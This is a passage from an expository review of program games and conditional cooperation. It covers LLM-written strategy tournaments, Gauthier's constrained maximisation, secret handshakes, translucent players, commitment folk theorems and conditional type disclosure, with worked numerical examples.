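Each pair of agents had ten rounds of programming, and the researchers repeated this ten times. In each round, both agents wrote Python programs, which then played ten turns of the game against each other. Before writing its next program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The games were the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one.

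All three types of agent generally did best against cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited moderately. Deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they relied more on how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Much of what the experiment measured was therefore ordinary reciprocity, which doesn't need visible code.

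The researchers also calculated what would happen if types with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the initial mixture. The same model wrote the programs for all the agents, so the three types differed only in their instructions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that the model's training data may have included literature on these strategies.

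Glass's strategies are short documents in plain English instead of code. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads two of them and decides what one would do to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same games again as a check. One player receives an amount of money and either splits it equally or keeps it all, and the players in each pair take both roles. Each extra unit of money adds fewer points than the one before, so if the amount is 60, sharing lowers the giver's score by only 0.68 points and raises the receiver's by 3.43. Together, the two roles make a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of about T=7.54, R=6.87, P=4.11 and S=3.43.

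Glass wrote nine strategies himself. Seven shared with some opponents and not others, one always shared, and one always kept everything. The one that kept everything came last and the one that always shared came second to last, which Glass takes as support for conditional cooperation. However, his choice of strategies largely determined this result, because all seven conditional strategies refused to share with an opponent that always kept everything.

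The order at the top is more revealing. These are the three leading strategies, with scores that follow from the judge's decisions and an amount of 60:

- Mirror (59.05) shares with anyone who would share with it.
- Cooperation coalition (59.01) shares with cooperative strategies, but not with those that are too generous to others.
- Chivalry (57.65) treats each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares, which makes it a tester written in English.

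Cooperation coalition refuses to share with strategies that always share. Chivalry refuses to share with it for that reason, and Cooperation coalition also refuses to share with Chivalry. Mirror shares with both, both share with Mirror, and Mirror comes first by 0.05 points. Without Chivalry in the field, Cooperation coalition would have beaten Mirror by 2.7 points. Without Cooperation coalition, Chivalry would have won. The judge reads only two documents at a time, so removing a strategy changes which points count but not how the remaining strategies treat each other.

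### What a small field can support

A tournament score averages a program's results against all the other entries, weighted equally. In 2013 that meant 20 opponents, written by people who had seen the announcement, were willing to use Scheme and had time to enter. Running the programs 100 times removes most of the luck from their scores, but it doesn't make those opponents more typical. The same is true of the 1,000 runs in 2014, which mostly repeated the same matches with the same results.

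Leaving out matches between copies of the same program also matters. The program that did best on average in 2013 defected against everything except CooperateBots, so it would also defect against copies of itself. It did well as one program among 21, but would do badly if its success led others to adopt it. After the 2014 tournament, the organiser matched entries against themselves, and most of them, including the top four, cooperated.

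These tournaments were therefore too small, and their entrants too particular, to identify the best program in general. But the 2014 leaders show that programs by different authors can cooperate for a whole match by simulating each other, even if they share no source code. The results of individual matches are more useful than the rankings because an agent can weight them by how likely it thinks it is to meet each kind of opponent, though only for the kinds that somebody entered.

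## When does conditional cooperation pay if partners are recognised only imperfectly?

The programs described so far can, in theory, predict exactly how an opponent will treat them. But people must judge each other from reputation, manner and past behaviour, and they sometimes get it wrong. The philosopher David Gauthier analysed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) how such mistakes affect the case for cooperating, almost twenty years before Tennenholtz's program equilibrium.

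Gauthier was answering the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who accepts that making agreements can benefit him but sees no reason to keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. Gauthier compares two dispositions. Straightforward maximisers do whatever is best for themselves given what others do, so in a prisoner's dilemma they always defect. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they take to be like themselves and defect against those they take to be straightforward maximisers.

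The Foole can argue that straightforward maximisers do better whatever others are like, because they get more from people who cooperate and no less from people who defect. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, reports Gauthier's reply that this argument wrongly assumes others will behave the same way whichever disposition a person has. If everyone's disposition is visible, nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser, who therefore cannot exploit anyone. But Gauthier accepted that real people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty.

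### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier scales the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator gives 1 and being exploited gives 0. Mutual cooperation gives u'' and mutual defection gives u', with u'' the larger. He then needs three probabilities:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate. If they don't, both defect.
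- q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained maximiser will manage to exploit them.

Everyone can expect at least u' if nobody cooperates. Constrained maximisers meet one of their own kind with probability r and cooperate with probability p, which gains them u'' − u'. They meet a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r and fall victim with probability q, which costs them u'. Their expected payoff is

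u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

Straightforward maximisers get u' plus whatever they gain by exploiting constrained maximisers:

u' + rq(1 − u').

Constrained maximisers do better if the first amount is larger. Subtracting u' from both and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

The first term compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating, and it is the same for every population. The second term reflects what constrained maximisers lose to straightforward ones, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

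Dividing the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 by three puts them on this scale, so u' is 1/3 and u'' is 2/3. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1/r − 1, so the condition becomes p/q > 1 + 1/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed | If p is 90%, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 2 | 45% |
| One half | 3 | 30% |
| One tenth | 11 | 8.2% |
| One hundredth | 101 | 0.9% |

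A rare cooperator needs very good judgement because most of the people it could misjudge are defectors. Suppose a tenth of the population are constrained maximisers, p is 88% and q is 8%, so p/q is 11. In 1,000 meetings, a constrained maximiser cooperates successfully with 88 of the 100 others like itself and gains 88 points. It is also exploited by 72 of the 900 straightforward maximisers and loses 72 points, for a net gain of 16. A straightforward maximiser also gains 16 points, by exploiting 8 of the 100 constrained maximisers for 2 extra points each.

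If q is zero, constrained maximisers do better at any share of the population above zero, as FairBot did among conditional cooperators and defectors. But if q is above zero, they do better only if p is more than twice q, even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser.

Rare cooperators can improve their position by being more cautious. With r at one tenth, lowering q by one percentage point raises their average payoff nine times as much as raising p by the same amount. For example, with p at 80% and q at 10%, constrained maximisers average 0.99 points and straightforward maximisers 1.02. If stricter standards cut p to 40% and q to 2%, constrained maximisers miss more than half of their chances to cooperate, but they now do better than straightforward maximisers, averaging 1.022 points against 1.004.

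Gauthier thought people had good reason to get better at detecting each other's dispositions, and that failing to develop this ability was irrational. But straightforward maximisers have a similar reason to get better at disguising their own.

Gauthier leaves out the case where only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other, cooperates and is accidentally exploited. Adding it does surprisingly little harm to his argument. Suppose each recognises the other with probability a, independently. With the usual payoffs, the condition becomes a/q > 1 + 1/r, with a replacing p. This is easier to meet, because p, the probability of mutual recognition, is only a². If a is 80%, for example, p is 64%. The accidents help on average because the two players get 3 points between them when only one cooperates, but only 2 when both defect.

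### When everyone else is choosing too

The condition determines which disposition is better for a person at a given r, but other people may be making the same choice. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for a single actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules. He argues that two rational actors who face each other will both choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

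The difficulty appears when the two dispositions are treated as moves in a game. With p at 80% and q at 10%, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.9, 1.2 |
| **Straightforward** | 1.2, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

This is now an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so each player does best to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. Constrained maximisation is the better choice if the other player has more than a 1/7 chance of choosing it. Two players will both choose it if each thinks the other's chance is above 1/7, and will both choose straightforward maximisation if each thinks it is below. Both outcomes are equilibria, and Gauthier's condition doesn't determine which one they will reach.

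The same figure is the threshold if the more successful disposition spreads through a population. A population that starts with more than 1/7 constrained maximisers moves towards having only constrained maximisers, while one that starts with fewer loses them all.

Uzan-Milofsky writes in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006) that Gauthier came to think the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and that a theory of rational cooperation should solve an assurance game instead.

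### A less generous cooperator

Gauthier's calculation leaves out people who cooperate with everybody. A constrained maximiser cooperates with them if it knows they will cooperate. Peter Danielson thought a better agent would exploit them. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he built simple artificial players and ran them in a tournament of games including the prisoner's dilemma. He agreed with Gauthier that players with moral constraints could do better than amoral ones, but he proposed a tougher player, the reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only when it must to get the other player's cooperation, much as PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but not with CooperateBot.

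With perfect recognition, a reciprocal cooperator outscores a constrained maximiser as long as some unconditional cooperators remain, because it exploits them and the constrained maximiser does not. Danielson titles the chapter after his one on reciprocal cooperation "A moral monster?", which suggests that he thought this exploitation raised a moral question.

This advantage is harder to get when recognition is imperfect. Unconditional and conditional cooperators behave the same way towards anyone who cooperates, so telling them apart means knowing how they would treat a defector. Suppose a reciprocal cooperator meets someone who seems cooperative and thinks they are unconditional with probability s. If they are, defecting gains it a point. If they are conditional and see the defection coming, both players defect and the reciprocal cooperator gets 1 instead of 2. Defecting therefore raises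 its expected score only if s is above one half. A reciprocal cooperator that can't tell the two kinds apart would do best to cooperate with both unless most of them were unconditional.

Gauthier's constrained maximisers are also what he calls narrowly compliant, meaning that they cooperate only on terms close to fair and efficient. He thought that people known to accept any improvement on mutual defection would be offered very little more than they would get from mutual defection. This gives them a reason to refuse bad terms, but no reason to exploit someone who has offered good ones.

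### Is it rational to keep the agreement?

Suppose the condition holds and two constrained maximisers have recognised each other. Either could still get 3 instead of 2 by defecting at the last moment. The standard objection to Gauthier is that he shows only that having the disposition is beneficial, and a beneficial disposition can still lead to irrational acts. For example, a person might benefit from a reputation for a violent temper because others avoid provoking them, but it wouldn't follow that they should start a ruinous fight when somebody provokes them anyway.

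Gauthier replies that the rationality of an act depends on the disposition behind it. If constrained maximisation is the best disposition to have, it is rational to act on it, even when another act would benefit the agent more. In a passage that Uzan-Milofsky quotes, he says rational agents can do this because they can reflect on their standard of deliberation and change it. People who would reconsider at the last moment have not changed their standard. They are still straightforward maximisers, so people who judge dispositions fairly well will often refuse to cooperate with them.

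Uzan-Milofsky objects that when self-interest and mutual advantage conflict, people will naturally follow self-interest, and that calculating which disposition benefits them most overall won't be enough to change this. She also thinks that Gauthier's idea of full rationality already includes a demand for impartiality, so he assumes the morality he set out to derive. From 1993, Gauthier no longer defended the 1986 version of his theory, though he still believed that morality could rest on rational agreement.

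This dispute matters less in a program game, because the player chooses a program and then has no further decision to make. Choosing a program that cooperates can therefore be a best choice in the ordinary sense. The objection matters more for agents that are still deliberating when they have to act. LessWrong's argument that cheating fails in acausal trade, because partners predict it, has the same form as Gauthier's reply.

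### Secret handshakes and mimics

If constrained maximisers die out whenever they are too rare, it is hard to see how they could become common. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, describes one way this could happen in games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, each of which can resist any small group of newcomers once nearly everyone plays it. A population can get stuck on a strategy that gives everyone a low payoff. Robson shows that it can still escape if newcomers have a signal that does not reduce their payoff and that they can recognise in each other. They play the old strategy against everyone without the signal and the better strategy among themselves, so they do as well as everybody else against the old population and better when they meet each other.

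In an assurance game, for example, mutual cooperation might give each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A few newcomers with a secret handshake can enter a population of defectors by defecting against the others, which earns them 1, and cooperating with each other, which earns them 3. A player who copies the handshake has no reason to defect against a newcomer, because defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 3.

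In the prisoner's dilemma, the handshake works at first but imitation does pay. Let h be the share of newcomers, who cooperate with anyone who gives the signal, and m the share of mimics, who give the signal but always defect. With the usual payoffs, the averages are:

- 1 for ordinary defectors
- 1 + h − m for newcomers
- 1 + 2h for mimics

Without mimics, the newcomers outscore the defectors, however few newcomers there are. But mimics always outscore newcomers, so if higher-scoring strategies spread, the mimics eventually drive the newcomers out and everyone gets 1 again. A second group with a new signal could start the process over, so cooperation might come and go depending on how quickly mimics learn each signal.

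A signal can last if mimics lose enough points by faking it. If giving the signal loses mimics more than 1 point but loses newcomers nothing, mimics always do worse than newcomers. Tennenholtz's exact-match program is more fully protected because its signal is its own text, so a program that copies the signal also copies the behaviour and has to cooperate.

A free signal can also help if newcomers don't rely on it alone. If they defect against everyone without the signal and judge each person who gives it individually, with Gauthier's p and q as their chances of success and error, they beat the mimics when p/q is above 1 + 1/x. Here x is the share of newcomers among those who give the signal. At first x is close to 1, so newcomers need a ratio of only a little over 2. Without the signal, they would need a ratio above 101 if they were one in a hundred of the whole population. If they trusted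 the signal completely, p and q would both be 1, and the ratio would always be too low to beat the mimics.

### Players whose intentions leak

Gauthier's cooperators have to judge whom they are facing. A player who can't may still have reason to cooperate if the other player can detect its intentions. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, develop a general theory of such games. Standard game theory assumes that when one player switches actions, the others don't change theirs. Halpern and Pass instead let a player believe that the others might respond to the switch.

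The model specifies what each player believes the others would do if it acted differently. It does not represent leaks as signals passing between the players. If it did, a player who noticed a leak could change its action, this change could leak too, and so on, and it would be unclear what either player had intended to do.

A simple case gives an exact condition for cooperating. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and believes that the other will cooperate with probability β. If the player switches to defecting, there is a chance α that the other notices in time and defects as well. Staying with cooperation has an expected payoff of 2β. After a switch, the other cooperates with probability β(1 − α), so the player expects 1 + 2β(1 − α). Cooperating is at least as good if

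αβ ≥ 1/2.

Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. Cooperation is worthwhile if the probability the player assigns to the other cooperating, multiplied by the chance that its own defection would be detected, is at least c/b. If b is twice c, for example, a player who is 80% confident that the other will cooperate needs at least a 62.5% chance of detection. Below 50% confidence, even certain detection is not enough.

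Setting α to 1 gives the earlier threshold of one half for an agent that can't read its opponents but faces conditional cooperators who predict it perfectly. With α at 0, defecting is always better.

Leaks can make mutual cooperation stable, but the 2016 version of *Translucent Players* notes that one player cooperating while the other defects is still not an equilibrium. The cooperator gets 0 and could get at least 1 by defecting, whether or not the other player noticed. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as does every other Nash equilibrium.

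*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) uses the theory to explain why people cooperate with anonymous partners in computer-based experiments. In everyday life, people give themselves away and others react, both at the time and later. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people expect the same in the laboratory, where the expectation is arguably unwarranted. An agent deciding what it ought to do can't rely on this explanation, because it needs α to be the real chance that its partner will detect a defection and respond.

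## What can players achieve when their values are private but their commitments are visible?

In the prisoner's dilemma, FairBot and PrudentBot rely on both players knowing that each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If a player's values are private, the others may not know which outcomes it prefers, even if they can read its program perfectly.

Players who don't know each other's values may also not know how to punish a breach. Suppose Ann supplies Bob with water and electricity, and threatens to cut off one of them if he breaks an agreement. Bob would lose 4 points without one of them and nothing without the other. If Ann knows which one he needs, her threat deters any breach that gains him less than 4. If she has to guess, he expects to lose only 2, so a breach that gains him 3 is worth the risk.

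How much players can still cooperate depends mainly on whether they can prove their types and whether they can choose who sees the proof.

### Commitments without private values

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) studies the simpler case in which everyone's payoffs are known. Each player chooses a commitment device, which sets in advance how the player will act depending on the other player's device. The device could be a program that reads its opponent, or a lawyer. In the paper's example, a divorcing couple face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive with everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough lawyer or hiring none.

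A device responds to the other device rather than to the action it produces, which avoids the circularity of ordinary conditional promises.

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, some set of commitment devices can produce, in equilibrium, every pair of payoffs that meets two conditions. The players must be able to achieve the payoffs through some joint plan, and each must get at least the lowest payoff the other could hold them to. Either player may choose not to commit.

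The joint plan can include a shared lottery, which Tennenholtz's result did not allow. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each an average of 5. Programs that randomise independently will sometimes make the same choice, so the best equal payoff they can reach is 3.125, when each fights with probability 5/8.

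The devices of Kalai and colleagues toss the coin without an outsider. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, and the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the result is below one half, one player fights; otherwise, the other does. The result is random as long as either player picks at random, so neither can bias it.

### Private types and the temptation to lie

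Commitments can also pass on private information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places. Two players live at different places, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own. They can't talk, and must go to the same place to dig. Without commitments, they can find the treasure at most two thirds of the time.

Each player can now choose between two devices. A stubborn device always goes to its owner's home. A flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible device otherwise, they always find the treasure.

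Here both players want the same thing, so neither has any reason to mislead the other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one player does have a reason. Two countries are close to war over a territory worth 1 to each of them. Country 1 offers a share to country 2, which either accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, and each side bears its own costs. Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong, but country 1 does not.

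Suppose country 2 wins with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and war lowers each country's payoff by 0.1. A weak country 2 then expects 0.2 from war and a strong one expects 0.6, so neither will accept less. The table lists country 1's payoff first.

| | Country 2 is weak | Country 2 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| **Country 1 offers 0.2** | accepted: 0.8, 0.2 | war: 0.2, 0.6 |
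| **Country 1 offers 0.6** | accepted: 0.4, 0.6 | accepted: 0.4, 0.6 |

Let q be the prior probability that country 2 is strong. Country 1 expects 0.8 − 0.6q from the low offer and 0.4 from the high one, so it makes the low offer if q is below 2/3. If q is 0.6, for example, the low offer will probably lead to war, but country 1 still expects 0.44 from it.

War wastes 0.2 in total, so both countries could do better by agreeing on a division that reflects country 2's strength. They might give country 2 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, which splits the saved 0.2 equally. But a weak country 2 would then claim to be strong to get the larger share.

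### What Forges's theorem allows

To state the general results, let t be the list of all the players' types, where t_j is player j's type and t_−j is the list of everyone else's. Let μ(t) be the players' joint plan of action when their types are t, and let x_j(t_j) be the payoff player j expects when its type is t_j.

**Feasible** payoffs are those that some joint plan would produce:

x_j(t_j) = E[u_j(t, μ(t)) | t_j].

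The expectation is over the other players' types, given player j's own.

**Incentive compatible** payoffs leave no type with a reason to pose as another. For every type s_j that player j could claim to be,

x_j(t_j) ≥ E[u_j(t, μ(s_j, t_−j)) | t_j].

**Interim individually rational** payoffs are at least what player j could get if the others set out to punish it. "Interim" means that player j knows its own type but not theirs. The others must have some policy τ_−j, which may depend on their own types, such that for every type t_j,

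x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, (a_j, τ_−j(t_−j))) | t_j].

The punishers need one policy that works against every type of player j, because they may not know which type they face. For example, if Ann doesn't know which supply Bob needs, she can hold both types of Bob to a loss of 2 by choosing at random, but she can't hold both to a loss of 4.

Forges (2013) proved in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* that if players choose their devices after learning their own types, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet all three conditions. The first and third correspond to the conditions of Kalai and colleagues, and the second, incentive compatibility, is needed because types are private.

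In the war example, incentive compatibility greatly limits the possible agreements. A share of the territory is worth the same to a weak country as to a strong one, so an incentive-compatible peace must give country 2 the same share whether it is weak or strong. A strong country 2 needs at least 0.6, which leaves country 1 with at most 0.4. Country 2's harshest threat is to fight whatever the offer, but country 1 would still get 0.6 − 0.4q on average, so the threat can hold country 1 to the agreement only if q is at least 1/2. Visible commitments can therefore secure peace when q is between 1/2 and 2/3, where ordinary bargaining fails, but can't guarantee it when q is lower.

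The same problem arises in ordinary trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know how much they value a good, there is generally no voluntary, self-financing and incentive-compatible arrangement under which they trade whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Punishment is easier in some games than in Ann and Bob's. When players decide whether to pay for something they would all use, refusing to contribute may be the harshest punishment whatever the other player's values are. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* studies games with such "uniform" punishments, in which each player's values are independent of the others' and affect only its own payoff. When payoffs are known, commitments in a one-shot game can support the same outcomes as repeating the game forever. But if values are private, the repeated game may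 have no equilibrium even though the one-shot game with commitments has cooperative solutions.

### Disclosing types only to suitable partners

A weak country can't pose as a strong one if inspectors can check its army. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), Peters and Szentes studied contracts that refer to each other, disclose their owner's type and punish anyone who does not do the same. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that these contracts disclose the type to everyone, including any player who has broken the agreement, who can then use the information against the players punishing it. This makes the set of equilibrium payoffs smaller than Forges's set.

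DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore let each device decide, separately for every other player, whether to disclose its owner's type. Any disclosure is always true. They prove that the equilibrium payoffs are then exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational, so they no longer need to be incentive compatible.

To show that any such payoffs can be an equilibrium, they give every player a device with these instructions:

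- If every other player has the agreed device, disclose the owner's type to all of them and carry out the joint plan.
- If one player has a different device, hide the owner's type from that player, disclose it to the rest, and join them in the policy that punishes that player.

When everyone submits the agreed device, all the types become known and the players can carry out the plan. A player who submits something else faces the punishment policy. By the definition of interim individual rationality, that player can expect no more than it would have got from the plan. This holds for every type, so the punishers don't need to know which type they are punishing.

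The punishers must hide their types from the player they are punishing. The condition limits what that player can get by choosing one action without knowing the punishers' types. If the player knew their types, it could choose a different action for each combination and might do better than under the plan. The punishers still disclose their types to each other because their policy may depend on them.

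The theorem also holds in the other direction, so the payoffs of any equilibrium of the devices are feasible and interim individually rational. They are feasible because the players' devices together amount to a joint plan. Suppose they were not interim individually rational for player j. Player j could decline to commit, and the other devices could detect this but not which action it then took. Whatever policy they responded with, at least one type of player j would have an action that earned more than its equilibrium payoff. That type would gain by declining to commit, so the original devices would not be an equilibrium.

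### When inspectors would see too much

If country 2 can prove its strength and has nothing else to hide, it doesn't need conditional disclosure. A strong country will invite inspectors, because country 1 will then offer it 0.6 instead of 0.2. Country 1 will therefore infer that a country that refuses inspection is weak. Economists call this unravelling, because each type that discloses makes silence reveal more about the types that remain.

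DiGiovanni and Clifton add a complication that stops it. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army will discover where it is. Country 1 can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. Suppose hitting the weak point raises country 1's payoff by 0.15 and lowers country 2's by 0.2, while attacking the wrong place lowers country 1's payoff by 0.25. Country 1 won't attack without knowing where the weak point is, because it would lose 0.05 on average.

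If a strong country 2 admits inspectors, country 1 offers it 0.6 but then attacks its weak point, which reduces its payoff to 0.4. Country 2 expects 0.6 from refusing inspection and fighting, so it refuses. If q is below 2/3, country 1 makes the low offer and the countries go to war, even though country 2 could have proved its strength at any time.

Conditional disclosure avoids this. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning, and not to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 and a weak one gets 0.3, each 0.1 more than it would expect from war. Country 1 also gets 0.1 more than it would from fighting either type. A weak country 2 would prefer the strong country's share but can't get it, because the inspectors will see that it is weak.

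In the same example, a punisher must keep its type hidden. If country 1 breaks the agreement and country 2 responds with war, country 1 expects 0.6 − 0.4q, less than the 0.7 − 0.4q it would get from the agreement. But if country 2 had already shown country 1 the weak point, country 1 could add a successful sneak attack and expect 0.75 − 0.4q, which is more than it would get from the agreement for any value of q.

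Country 1 may still have reason to dislike this agreement. With q at 0.25, it would average 0.65 by making the low offer in ordinary bargaining, but the agreement gives it only 0.6. The agreement is still an equilibrium because country 2's device commits country 2 to fight over any other offer, which would leave country 1 with 0.5. Individual rationality in these theorems requires only that a player do at least as well as under the harshest punishment, so a player may do worse than it would without any commitments. In Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, by contrast, the contracts are void if the players don't agree, and each player is free to act as it likes.

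### How much disclosure is enough

An earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper compares different powers of disclosure. "Full" disclosure means that a player can disclose only its whole type or nothing, as when inspectors would see both the army and the weak point. "Partial" disclosure means that it can also disclose part of its type. The table gives conditions under which *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) shows that players with visible commitments can achieve a given set of payoffs. In every case the payoffs must also be feasible and interim individually rational.

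| | Full disclosure only | Partial disclosure possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional on the other player's device** | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| **Unconditional** | Every type discloses itself anyway, or the payoffs are incentive compatible | Every type discloses itself anyway, or the payoffs are incentive compatible for whatever stays hidden |

If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, unconditional disclosure would be enough for peace. A strong country would show its army, and a weak one would reveal its weakness by refusing. Neither side's share depends on where the weak point is, so country 2 would have no reason to lie about it and country 1 would not need to know it.

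Letting players disclose only part of their type doesn't always prevent fights when both sides would prefer a settlement. In a more complicated example, a village's warriors hide on a mountain, and those camped higher up are tougher. An attacker drops its paratroopers where it expects the warriors to be, and the village wants the paratroopers to land as high as possible. Villages with high camps gain by disclosing them, but villages with low camps keep quiet so that the paratroopers land higher. With fighting costs of 0.1 on each side, about 62% of possible camps stay hidden. When a camp is hidden, the attacker demands the whole territory and the village fights, though for some of these camps there is a settlement that both sides would prefer.

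Conditional disclosure can also raise total payoffs when players disagree about who should get something. Suppose two firms bid for a good, and both pay their bids whether they win or not. Each firm's valuation v is private and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Kovenock, Morath and Münster found an equilibrium in which neither firm discloses its valuation and each bids v²/2. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 expects a payoff of 0.32.

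With conditional disclosure, the firms could agree that the one with the higher valuation will make a tiny bid and the other will bid nothing. The firm with a valuation of 0.8 would win 80% of the time at almost no cost, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.64. This agreement isn't incentive compatible, since the losing firm would have liked to claim a higher valuation. Without disclosure, both firms could bid nothing and let a coin toss decide the winner. Averaged over all valuations, the firms' combined payoff is 1/3 from ordinary bidding, 1/2 from the coin toss and almost 2/3 from conditional disclosure. But firms with valuations below one half expect more from the coin toss than from the agreement.

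### What the theorem takes for granted

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their model as an idealised standard, and say that no human institution or AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that it requires. Some of the model's other assumptions matter even for agents that have both.

The players must have a **common prior**, meaning that they agree on how likely each combination of types is. In the war example, conditional disclosure hardly depends on this, because country 1 gets 0.1 more from the agreement than from war against either type. Agreements that benefit a player only on average depend on it more. For example, country 1 is willing to offer 0.6 to both types only if it thinks q is at least one half, whatever country 2 believes. An acausal trader's prior over partners may be very different from its partners' priors.

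**Verifiable types.** Proving what somebody wants is harder than proving how many tanks they have, which inspectors can count. A program's code may contain its values, but publishing the code would disclose them to everyone. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a program that approximates their devices, which raises the question of how it can show its rule while hiding its values.

A player may be able to show a commitment without publishing all of it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) offers a partial solution for someone who sets rules for others, such as an auctioneer. The designer publishes an encrypted version of the rules with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows participants that the hidden rules have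 certain properties while revealing nothing else. A second proof later shows that the announced outcome follows from those rules. This keeps the rules private, but can't show that participants reported their values truthfully.

The theorem assumes that everyone whose information is needed for a punishment has committed to provide it. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. In its model, principals, such as competing auctioneers, commit to rules for responding to messages from privately informed agents, but the agents make no commitments.

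In their example, principal 1 can hold principal 2 to its lowest payoff of 5 only by matching its decision to a state of the world that two of the three agents know. If principal 2 keeps its decision secret, the agents can be willing to report the state truthfully. But principal 2 can instead randomise its decision, slightly favouring one option, and tell only one of the informed agents what it chose. In some cases that agent will want the same thing as principal 2 and would mislead principal 1 if its report made a difference, so principal 1 has to rely on the other informed agent. That agent knows only which option principal 2 is more likely to have chosen, and it prefers the same response from principal 1 in both states. The punishment therefore fails, and principal 2 is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 5 1/6.

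Attar and colleagues note that this remains true even if the principals can condition their commitments on each other's, as in Kalai and colleagues or Peters and Szentes. The result limits how far DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem applies when a punishment depends on outsiders. It doesn't contradict the theorem, in which the punishers' devices carry out the punishment whatever their owners have since learned.

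Attar and colleagues also describe an approach by Peters and Troncoso-Valverde in which players send encrypted reports of their types before they see each other's commitments. Players don't yet know whether they will have to punish anyone, so they can't adjust their reports to avoid doing so. With enough players, this approach can support any incentive-compatible and individually rational outcome.

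The theorem shows which payoffs are possible but doesn't determine which one the players will reach. In the war example, any agreement that gives country 1 and each type of country 2 at least what they expect from war can be an equilibrium. Country 1 would like to offer 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one, and keep all the savings from peace. The theorem gives no reason to expect the equal split instead. Fighting regardless also remains possible. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, however much the programs can see of each other.

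The devices in the theorem, like Tennenholtz's program, accept only exact matches, so a mismatch leads to losses. If country 1 submits the device for the agreement that favours it and country 2 submits the device for the equal split, they fight and lose a combined 0.2 over a difference of 0.1.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that research on program games has mostly studied equilibria, not what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. Kalai and colleagues compare coordinating to a buyer and a seller each picking a contract from a large pile, where the sale happens only if they pick the same one. They think the two would probably agree on one if they could talk beforehand, even if nothing they said was binding.

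## How can a program reveal its values only to programs that will cooperate?

The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem accept only exact matches, so even two programs with the same rule worded differently would end up at war. A more tolerant program would check how the other program behaves, and would disclose its owner's type and keep to the agreement if the other program will do the same.

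This rule is circular when both countries use it. Country 2's program must confirm that country 1's will keep the agreement before it discloses the weak point. Country 1's program must confirm that country 2's will disclose before it commits to the agreement. Each program waits for the other, so neither produces an answer.

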